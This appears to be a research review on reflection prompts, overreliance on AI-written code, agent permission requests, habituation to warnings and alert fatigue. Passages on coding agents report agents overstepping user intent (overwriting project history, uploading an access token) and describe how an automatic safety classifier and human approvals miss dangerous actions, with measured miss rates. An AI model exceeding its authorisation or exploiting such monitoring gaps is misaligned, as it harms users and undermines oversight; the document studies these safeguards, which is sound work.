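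Programmers may not raise security with an AI assistant unless they are reminded to. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and observed coding sessions with an AI assistant. Nobody in the sessions mentioned security in their first prompt, including people who had just explained the relevant risks in their interviews.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work to measure which ones programmers catch. Each of 36 programmers used the agent on six short tasks and could hand in a solution once it passed an automatic check. The agent's code was right in two tasks. In another two it failed the check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the less obvious requirements.

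Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, so their overreliance rate was 61%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers had told everyone at the start that the check covered only basic functions, which was in effect a disclaimer, but it wasn't enough to prevent overreliance.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed the check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first half. By then they had seen the results for their first three solutions, which may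 explain the improvement, but they had also had more practice.

Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that making people wait would help, because finding and fixing a defect takes time.

### Code review and the trouble with counting reversals

Programmers submit a change as a pull request, and another programmer usually reviews it before the team merges it. The profession adopted code review long before AI. It provides a pause for thought, with the advantage that a second person does the thinking.

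*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double output with AI. The company reached that goal in ten months. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, but the number of reviewers did not keep up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
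| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise. Reversals are a poor measure of missed errors, so this is weak evidence that human review had been catching little or that the software had replaced it successfully.

A team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. If fewer people read the code, fewer can notice problems, so weaker review could let in more errors without raising the rate of reversals. Dissanayake's silent defects had all passed the automatic check, and a team that merged them would have had no obvious reason to look again. Insecure password storage can go unnoticed until someone steals the passwords.

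Programmers often repair a fault with a new change instead of removing the old one, so He et al. looked for such repairs too. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This is reassuring but imprecise, because the researchers could not see whether the fix touched the same files as the original change.

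If output doubles and the rate of reversals stays constant, the number of reversals doubles too. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold. They treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out other costs, such as outages or code that is harder to maintain. That seems right. A company could check whether reviewers catch errors by planting some, or by tracing each outage to the change that caused it.

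*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. The reviews shifted the experts' attention and helped them find more minor problems, but did not help them find additional serious ones or save time. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that the tool often missed critical security flaws and mostly commented on matters like style and typos. Newer models probably miss less, but a list of minor comments can still distract a reviewer from a serious error it leaves out.

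### Reminders, highlights and editable steps

A one-sentence instruction can make a large difference if programmers see it before they start work. For *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues asked 80 freelance developers in 2024 to write code for registering new users. They told half of them: "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." Separately, they told half of the 80 to use an AI tool of their choice.

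Without the security sentence, 32 of 40 people first handed in code that left the passwords unprotected, compared with 9 of 40 with it. Among those told to use AI, the average security score rose from 0.3 to 3.3 out of 7. The researchers then asked the 41 people who had left the passwords unprotected to fix this, and 35 handed in a new version, usually a much safer one.

This is some of the best evidence in any profession for the inattention theory behind accuracy prompts. Many of these developers could protect a password, or get an AI to do it, but hadn't thought to. The sentence was also specific about what to look for, unlike a general request to check for accuracy, and it came early enough for them to pass it on to the AI. Of the thirteen people who received both instructions and did use AI, none left the passwords unprotected in their first version, though some chose weak protection.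 The same sentence may achieve less in a code editor, because here it came from the client and was part of the job.

A warning that comes after the AI's answer has to change a programmer's mind about an answer that already looks finished. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelance developers a chatbot that recommended MD5, an outdated way of protecting passwords that attackers can break quickly. Of those notified that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak method, mistakenly believing it was secure. The experiment had 76 participants in four groups, so the exact share is uncertain. The result is still discouraging, because the warning identified the specific problem.

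Designers have also tried highlighting the parts of AI-written code that programmers may need to check. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each one, so an editor can highlight the improbable ones. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) reports an experiment in which 30 programmers got no benefit from these highlights. One likely reason is that an improbable token isn't necessarily wrong. A model may give a low probability to a variable's name because many other names would work as well, and a high probability to a common mistake. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit did help them finish faster and make more targeted edits. These highlights predict what a programmer will want to change, which is more useful to her than knowing how predictable the code is.

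Another approach is to split the task into steps. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of data analysis in which the AI listed its subgoals and assumptions for users to edit. Users became better at verifying and steering the results. The effort account from the maze experiments would predict this, because checking whether the AI should have dropped incomplete records is easier than finding the line of code that drops them. Checking the steps won't expose a mistake in code that implements a sound step, and questions about an AI's plan for a piece of writing have the same limitation.

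Some techniques aim to teach programming instead of catching errors. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) presents seven ways for novices to work with generated code. In one, the learner has to put scrambled lines of the AI's code back in order. The most effective one leads the learner through the problem, asking what each step should do before revealing its code.

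These are cognitive forcing functions, but the researchers judged them by what people could later do without AI. A technique can do well on that measure and still let errors through. For example, a learner who solves the scrambled puzzle perfectly also reproduces any mistake in the AI's code. Having learners say what a step should do before they see its code is more promising for catching errors, because it is a form of deciding first.

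Learning could also help programmers deal with errors later. In Dissanayake's experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. An experienced programmer already has most of that knowledge, so under a deadline the same exercise would mainly delay her.

### What happens when an agent asks for permission

Coding agents usually have a built-in cognitive forcing function. Before running a command, the agent displays a permission request and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Many products also offer a button that approves all similar requests in future.

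Confirmation requests often give the user little to think about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that paper's collection. In 80 of those 105, users had turned off the requests or approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

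Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of the commands they were asked about, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't measure overreliance, because users would be reviewing perfectly if 97% of the commands were harmless and they refused exactly the other 3%.

There are better signs that users read what they are asked to approve. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject it because they want something different, but they are evidently reading it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful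 over time. People probably overstate their care in such surveys.

In the most direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that resembles habituation.

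This result may understate how often programmers catch dangerous commands. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers because they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Even so, if testers caught one in seven dangerous commands, it seems unlikely that ordinary users catch nearly all of them.

People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven, by a rough calculation from the published figures.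 They could have done better because the actions were everyday ones, or because unwanted actions were common, whereas Anthropic's test had a single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

Yan also tested letting people set rules in advance, a popular remedy for too many requests. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. This group saw fewer requests but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

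### Handing the question to a second model

Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans use "auto mode" by default. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking. A second AI model reviews riskier actions, such as most shell commands, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorized. The agent then tries another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode.

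In the test with paid testers, the second model blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers' review would have raised that only to 89.6%, because they refused just six commands that the model would have allowed.

The model does worse on real cases. Anthropic reports that in an earlier evaluation, the model missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions that went beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

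Sending a message, for example, is a mistake only if the user didn't want to send it, and she can judge that better than any model. This may be why automatic review blocked only roughly 54% of the unwanted actions in Yan's experiment, no better than people did.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The company still recommends that people manually review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

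### Tests, sandboxes and undo

Software teams also have protections that don't depend on someone paying attention at the right moment. A sandbox limits the agent to certain files and services. Version control keeps earlier copies of the code that a programmer can restore.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a person | Actions the person recognizes as harmful or unwanted | A rare danger among routine requests, or a command with unclear effects |
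| Automated tests | Errors that someone wrote a test for | Silent defects, and damage from the agent's own commands |
| Review by a second model | Most commands that look dangerous | Actions that are harmful only because the user didn't want them |
| Sandbox | Damage outside the permitted area | Flaws in the code itself, and anything the agent needs wider access to do |
| Version control and backups | Permanent loss of code or data | Leaked passwords, sent messages and spent money |

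Each safeguard protects best at a different moment. Tests are most useful before a merge because they can run the same way on every change, but they would not have caught the silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment. A sandbox protects against an agent's commands, but not against an insecure sign-up page that the programmer later merges. Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

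Many permission requests are unnecessary when programmers can easily undo an agent's changes. Anthropic lets its agent edit project files without a check partly because programmers can review those edits through version control. According to Salerno and colleagues, GitHub's coding agent can save changes to a separate branch of the code but can't put them directly into the main one. These designs let programmers judge a finished piece of work instead of dozens of small steps, which many seem to prefer. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at key milestones.

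Undoing an action can't make exposed information secret again. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes a case where an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The engineer could cancel the token, but nobody could be sure it hadn't been copied first.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make clear whether an action can be undone. In the shop example, the agent could delete temporary files without asking and question the programmer only before an action like deleting the customer database: "This deletes 40,000 customer records. There is no backup. Did you ask for this?" She would be much more likely to read this warning if she hadn't already clicked "Approve" 50 times that morning, though none of these experiments tested requests that rare.

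## Do people stop noticing prompts they see again and again?

A programmer who clicks "Approve" without reading may be showing habituation, in which a person responds less to a prompt because she has seen it repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as an unconscious form of learning. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it, and they give less attention to later warnings that match the model. The model fades when they stop seeing the warning, so their attention partly recovers.

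Habituation to one kind of prompt can also spread to others that look like it. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. This can happen even when people consciously tell the two apart. Someone who closes pop-up boxes all day may therefore ignore a reflection prompt in a similar box the first time it appears.

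A prompt can also lose its effect over time, or stop working because the user has decided that such prompts are usually unnecessary. These problems have different remedies, as the example of the man with the blood thinner shows.

| | What happens | Would a break from the prompt help? | Would a new design help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect decay | He reads a prompt on Monday and has forgotten it by Friday | No, he needs another prompt | No |
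| Habituation | He has seen the same box 200 times and closes it without reading | Partly | Yes, for a while |
| Reasoned decision | He reads the box, recalls that the last 50 were needless, and carries on | No | No |

A prompt's effect can fade, which is a reason to show it more often, but people who see it too often may stop noticing it (habituation). Researchers can tell habituation from a reasoned decision to disregard a prompt by changing the wording of a familiar one, because people who still read it will notice. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarize, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its content changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

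### Five days in a scanner and three weeks in an app store

Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day, participants saw 260 images of security warnings and ordinary software for three seconds each, and rated how severe the warnings were. Twenty warnings always looked the same, while another 20 changed between viewings by turning red, gaining a symbol, jiggling or zooming in. Every warning appeared four times a day.

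Activity in brain areas that process images fell as the warnings repeated. The participants' eyes also stopped at fewer points, an average of 9.1 per viewing on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. The researchers mixed in new images each day to check whether tiredness alone explained the decline. Attention only partly recovered overnight. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, eye movements declined more slowly for the changing warnings, by about a third within a day and about a fifth across days.

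People don't normally see so many warnings in half an hour, and a person who recognizes a warning at a glance may still obey it. The team therefore ran a field experiment that measured behavior. They built an app store and asked students to download and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and had tested them on these rules.

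The analysis covers the 102 students who completed at least seven days. Some always saw the same warning design, while the others saw designs that kept changing.

| Warning design | Forbidden apps rejected at the start | Forbidden apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

This study is the best evidence that habituation changes what people do, because students saw the warnings at a realistic rate of fewer than five per weekday, or about 70 in total. A doctor or programmer could easily see 70 AI prompts in a week.

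Installing a forbidden app didn't harm any student, so the students may have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it was equally true of both groups. It therefore can't easily explain why the groups ended 21 points apart, but it could explain some of the 11-point fall among students who saw changing designs.

The field evidence for recovery is weaker. Students were more likely to reject a forbidden app after at least a day without warnings, but the result is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Changing the design did not improve recovery in either experiment.

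The students also had an easier task than most users of AI advice, because they knew which four permissions to look for and could find them in a short list. Checking whether medical advice is accurate takes more work each time, so people have more reason to skip a prompt to do it.

### Browser warnings that people still heed

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) studied the warnings browsers show when they can't confirm a website's identity. Between 55% and 100% of participants in their laboratory experiment ignored the warning, depending on the browser, according to Computerwoche's *Security certificate warnings don't work, researchers say*. Vance and colleagues add that participants remembered their responses to earlier warnings and repeated them, even when the risk was different.

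Later data from real browsing were much more encouraging and showed that a warning can keep working after millions of people have seen it. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, a quarter of the same kinds of warnings in Chrome, and a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's identity.

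Browser makers had redesigned their warnings by then, and Firefox made people take three steps to get past an identity warning. But the figures don't show how much the redesigns helped, because people in a laboratory may ignore a warning to finish an assigned task. The browser data are also counts of warnings and don't track individuals, so they can't show whether a person paid less attention to the tenth warning than to the first.

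People may have had better reasons to ignore some of these warnings than others. Felt's *Improving SSL warnings*, a set of slides from Chrome's security team, lists several causes of identity warnings that aren't attacks, including a wrong clock on the user's computer, a website owner's mistake and the login page of a public Wi-Fi network. A person who has often continued safely past such warnings may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too.

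### Doctors and alert fatigue

Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Doctors can usually override an alert, which means dismissing it and carrying on. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drugs that interact and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

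Overriding an alert can be the right decision, even though people often blame high override rates on alert fatigue. If a patient has taken two drugs together safely for years, her doctor may sensibly dismiss a warning about combining them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in many of which experts judged whether overrides were justified. Across those studies, the experts approved of 63% to 100% of drug-allergy overrides. For drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%, so wide that the override rate alone is almost useless for estimating how often doctors miss a real danger.

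In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. Clinicians might receive too many alerts at once to pick out the useful ones, or they might become desensitized to an alert over time (habituation). The team analyzed records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centers in and around New York City. Each clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year.

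The results favored the overload explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. By a rough calculation, a clinician who received four reminders per visit would accept slightly fewer in total than one who received the typical three or so. Extra reminders may therefore have displaced useful ones. But the comparison was observational, and clinicians who receive more reminders may have sicker patients and other reasons to postpone routine care. The researchers adjusted for illness, though probably not perfectly.

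Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Much of that drop could occur without any change in how clinicians respond to new reminders. If they accepted new reminders at the same rate as before and never accepted repeats, the same increase would lower average acceptance by about 7%.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of habituation to six newly introduced reminders, because acceptance did not start high and then fall. But the clinicians had already seen thousands of similar reminders. If habituation carries over to prompts that look alike, clinicians might respond weakly to a new one from the first day, leaving no later decline to detect.

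Other studies did find a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes another, at two large medical centers, in which the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Either change could reflect habituation or a reasoned judgment that the alerts were seldom useful.

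Alerts can still help when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports that almost all found better prescribing. If one alert in five improves a prescription, the system may be worthwhile, although the other four take up doctors' time and may lead them to ignore the useful one.

### When an alert blocks the doctor

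In 2006, researchers at two medical centers in Philadelphia tested an alert that was almost impossible to dismiss. It appeared when clinicians ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this "nearly hard stop" alert or to the hospitals' existing system, in which pharmacists intervened. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. According to Penn Medicine, this happened after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

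The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and all four had needed the drug immediately. The trial would have counted such a delay as a success if the doctor had not reordered the drug within ten minutes. The hard-stop group had 194 alerts, so about one in 50 caused a delay that the researchers considered clinically important.

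Blocking worked better for duplicate laboratory tests. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system that made doctors phone the laboratory before repeating any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors phoned about only 3% of the blocked orders. The measure saved an estimated $183,586 over two years, not counting the time doctors spent on calls. A duplicate test is usually less urgent than a drug, and a doctor who needs one can still phone for it.

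Both systems changed behavior because doctors couldn't just click past them. Habituation matters less when ignoring a prompt takes more effort than obeying it, but a doctor who is right to ignore it has to make that effort too. For AI advice, a block would be safest where waiting does little harm and the user can easily reach someone who can authorize an exception.

### What one sitting can predict

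Most experiments on reflection prompts for AI advice last a single session. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how people's behavior changes as they keep using the system. They divide the effect of assistance at any given time into two parts:

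total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is the difference the assistance makes to someone receiving it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between a long-term user and a first-time user at the same moment. It includes any change that comes with experience, so it can be positive if people learn to use the system better.

Suppose overreliance is 60% without a prompt, 45% among people seeing one for the first time, and 57% among people who have seen it for a month. The prompt reduces overreliance by 15 percentage points at first, but habituation reverses 12 of those, leaving a reduction of three. An experiment that showed each person the prompt only once would measure the 15-point reduction.

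That result would still be useful for someone who rarely sees the prompt. The man with the blood thinner may ask a chatbot about drug interactions twice a year, so he is almost a first-time user each time. The result would be a poor guide for a pharmacist who asks 40 such questions a day. A longer single session can reveal some early habituation, as with the paid testers who refused fewer dangerous commands from a coding agent after dozens of requests. Vance and colleagues found similar patterns in the laboratory and the field, which suggests that short experiments can predict the direction of change. Short experiments can't show how many weeks a prompt will remain effective.

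Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing when people start and stop receiving assistance, with some people receiving it throughout and others never receiving it. Researchers could then compare new and long-term users on any given day. They could also measure how people perform after the assistance ends, which would show whether a prompt had taught them to check for themselves.

### Two weeks with a chatbot that carries warnings

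In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested prompts during ordinary chatbot use over a longer period. They followed 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude for two weeks. A browser extension sent each reply to a second AI model, which checked it for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and possibly made-up information. In the first week, the extension recorded the findings without showing them. In the second, it put a small colored label under each reply that users could click for an explanation.

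The extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week, or about 34 per person. Almost everyone (44 of 45) said it had made them more aware of possible harms. But people challenged the chatbot, checked a fact with it or asked for sources after 10.8% of flagged replies when they could see the labels and 8.7% when they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This measure misses anyone who checked a claim elsewhere, but on average, participants reported verifying information slightly less in the second week and seeking alternative viewpoints significantly less. Some treated the extension as a safety net, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That is risky, because the model agreed with human reviewers only 75% of the time on whether a conversation contained a problem.

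The study cannot show whether habituation caused the weak response. It had no control group, and its comparison averaged over the whole week, so a strong reaction on the first day could have faded by the third. The researchers also paid participants up to $40 to rate the labels, which probably kept them looking at the labels longer than most people would.

Some participants may have come to depend on the labels. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 of the 45 said they now verified replies more than before, but one said, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." In the workshop paper on skill and reliance, De Jong warns that professionals may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, or that the prompt may replace their own habit of checking.

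There is a little evidence that a prompt's questions can stay with people. In *Stop Writing for Me* (2026), participants used an AI tool that asked questions about a character they were interpreting instead of writing for them. After losing access to the tool, they rated their tendency to recall its style of question or ask themselves similar ones at an average of 4.87 on a seven-point scale. These ratings were self-reported, and the task didn't require participants to catch an AI's mistakes.

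People's skills can change over weeks too. MIT News describes a study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged news headlines with images. Those who had used AI to verify facts became worse at detecting misinformation when they no longer had the AI. A single session would have missed this decline, which makes a long trial of reflection prompts more valuable. Such a trial is feasible, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recruited 1,400 adults and had those with access to an AI complete 12 conversations over three weeks.

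### Variety, rarity and fewer needless prompts

Changing a prompt's appearance has the strongest experimental support of the proposed remedies. The steady effect of the varied Twitter ads fits this, but that trial had no comparison group that saw the same ad every time. The experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* suggest that making a prompt look and work differently from everyday notifications would also help.

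Changing a prompt's color won't help if a user has reasonably concluded that the prompts are needless. A chatbot could instead vary what it asks, for example by naming the two drugs in the user's question. That would give the user something new to read and a specific point to check, but the studies of changing warnings varied only their appearance, so they did not test this approach.

The evidence for showing prompts less often is more indirect. Vance and colleagues summarize a 2014 experiment in which frequent exposure to a message cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. The effect of a rare general reminder may fade long before the next one appears, but this matters less for a prompt shown beside the advice.

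An interface could save its prompts for moments when people are most likely to accept advice uncritically. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a ten-second wait before users' final decisions, imposed only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. Compared with no intervention, the wait reduced inappropriate reliance and made decisions more accurate. The study does not show that people would habituate less to an occasional pause than to a constant one. A real interface would also need a way to estimate how much its user trusts it.

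If people ignore prompts for good reason, the obvious remedy is to remove the needless ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after a hospital dropped irrelevant alerts. But a lower override rate does not prove that doctors paid more attention. If doctors override 90 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, the rate falls to 80% with no change in how they treat the other 50. A better test would be whether doctors accept more of the alerts that remain. Even if they don't, removing the others would save them time.

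Needless prompts are also harder to identify for AI advice. Whether a prompt is needed depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. A browser can sometimes detect that a computer's clock caused a warning, but a chatbot often can't identify which of its answers are sound. Repeated prompts aren't always safe to remove either. In the second week of Elangovan and colleagues' study, nearly three in ten flags repeated a concern from the previous few replies. Hiding those flags would have made the labels less tiresome, but a second warning that the AI may have invented something might have pointed to a different false claim.

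## When is a reflection prompt worth its cost?

A reflection prompt takes up the user's time whether or not the advice is wrong, and it sometimes leads her to reject good advice. It is worth showing only if the errors it prevents outweigh these costs. For a single answer, the net benefit is

*pqL* − (1 − *p*)*rG* − *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *q* is the chance that the prompt stops the user from accepting wrong advice, and *L* is the loss she avoids when it does. If the advice is right, *r* is the chance that the prompt makes her reject it, and *G* is what she loses by rejecting it. Every prompt also takes time and attention, whose value to her is *c*.

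Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. A 20-second reflection prompt stops users from accepting 30% of the wrong answers but makes them reject 1% of the right ones. The designer can show it with every answer or only with those that a trigger flags. The trigger flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Prompt on every answer | Prompt on flagged answers only |
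|---|---|---|
| Prompts shown | 1,000 | 135 |
| Errors prevented | 15 | 12 |
| Right answers rejected | 9.5 | About 1 |
| Time spent on prompts | 5.6 hours | 45 minutes |

Showing the prompt only when the trigger fires keeps four-fifths of the benefit and takes less than a seventh of the time. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI systems, calls this approach selective friction. In its version, the user always sees the model's prediction, and a yellow flag appears only when the model is uncertain.

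The example assumes a more effective prompt than these studies found. In the meal experiment, forcing designs cut acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient by 16 points, and AI Watchdog's dismissible warnings had an effect of similar size. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

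The rate of wrong rejections matters even more. By a rough calculation, the forcing designs in the meal experiment made users about five percentage points more likely to reject correct advice. At that rate, prompting on all 1,000 answers would prevent 8 errors but cause about 48 wrong rejections. The AI in that experiment was wrong a quarter of the time, so its users had more reason to be suspicious than users of a better system would.

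### Rarer errors and higher stakes

Losses are easier to compare when we measure them all in minutes. Suppose a user who rejects a right answer loses ten minutes, perhaps by calling a pharmacist. The table shows how large the loss from an accepted error has to be before the prompt prevents more loss than it causes.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Break-even loss, prompt on every answer | Break-even loss, prompt on flagged answers only |
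|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 2.4 hours | 19 minutes |
| 0.1% | 24 hours | 3 hours |

As errors become rarer, the benefit of a prompt shrinks in proportion, but the time it takes users hardly changes. At an error rate of 0.1%, a prompt on every answer would be absurd for restaurant recommendations but could still be worthwhile for drug interactions, because preventing a fatal bleed justifies a combined day of waiting across thousands of users.

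Higher stakes don't always make the prompt more worthwhile, because *G* can rise along with *L*. In the Philadelphia trial of the warfarin alert, four patients had to wait for drugs they needed immediately. If a wrong rejection does as much harm as a wrong acceptance, the prompt in the example does more harm than good when fewer than about 3.2% of answers are wrong, even if it takes no time. With the trigger, that threshold falls to about 0.4%.

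The model also gives a rule for when to prompt. A prompt is worth showing if

*p* > (*rG* + *c*) / (*qL* + *rG*).

With the figures above, a prompt to catch an error that would waste two minutes is justified only if the answer has more than a 62% chance of being wrong. If the error would waste a day, a 0.1% chance is enough. A good trigger therefore needs to estimate both how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter.

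### Triggers based on the stakes

The simplest approach is to choose by topic. A chatbot could prompt users to reflect on answers about medicines and legal deadlines but not about houseplants. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 39% of 1,000 American AI users said they already double-check answers because a subject is high-stakes. In one of the paper's experiments, people rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than answers about gardening or physics. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones in medicine than in the other topics, so a prompt could still help if it gave them something specific to check.

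A question's topic is an imperfect guide to its stakes. "What can I take for a sore back?" sounds routine, but the answer can be dangerous if the user takes a blood thinner and hasn't mentioned it.

For an AI agent, the trigger can be an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic aims the automatic check on commands in Claude Code at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The blog gu-log (2026) summarizes Anthropic's test results for each stage of an earlier version. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

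Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about nine of them and raise about 850 false alarms. Both stages together would catch about eight and raise 40 false alarms. If every alarm led to a question for the user, using only the first stage would catch one more dangerous action but interrupt her needlessly about 800 more times, and she would probably start approving requests without reading them. Error rates like these also depend heavily on the test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which the check missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

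### Triggers based on doubt

A model can also output a confidence rating with an answer, and the interface can prompt the user when that rating is low. Researchers often measure how well these ratings work using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The trigger in the example needs an AUROC of about 0.93, according to a rough calculation that assumes the ratings follow a bell curve.

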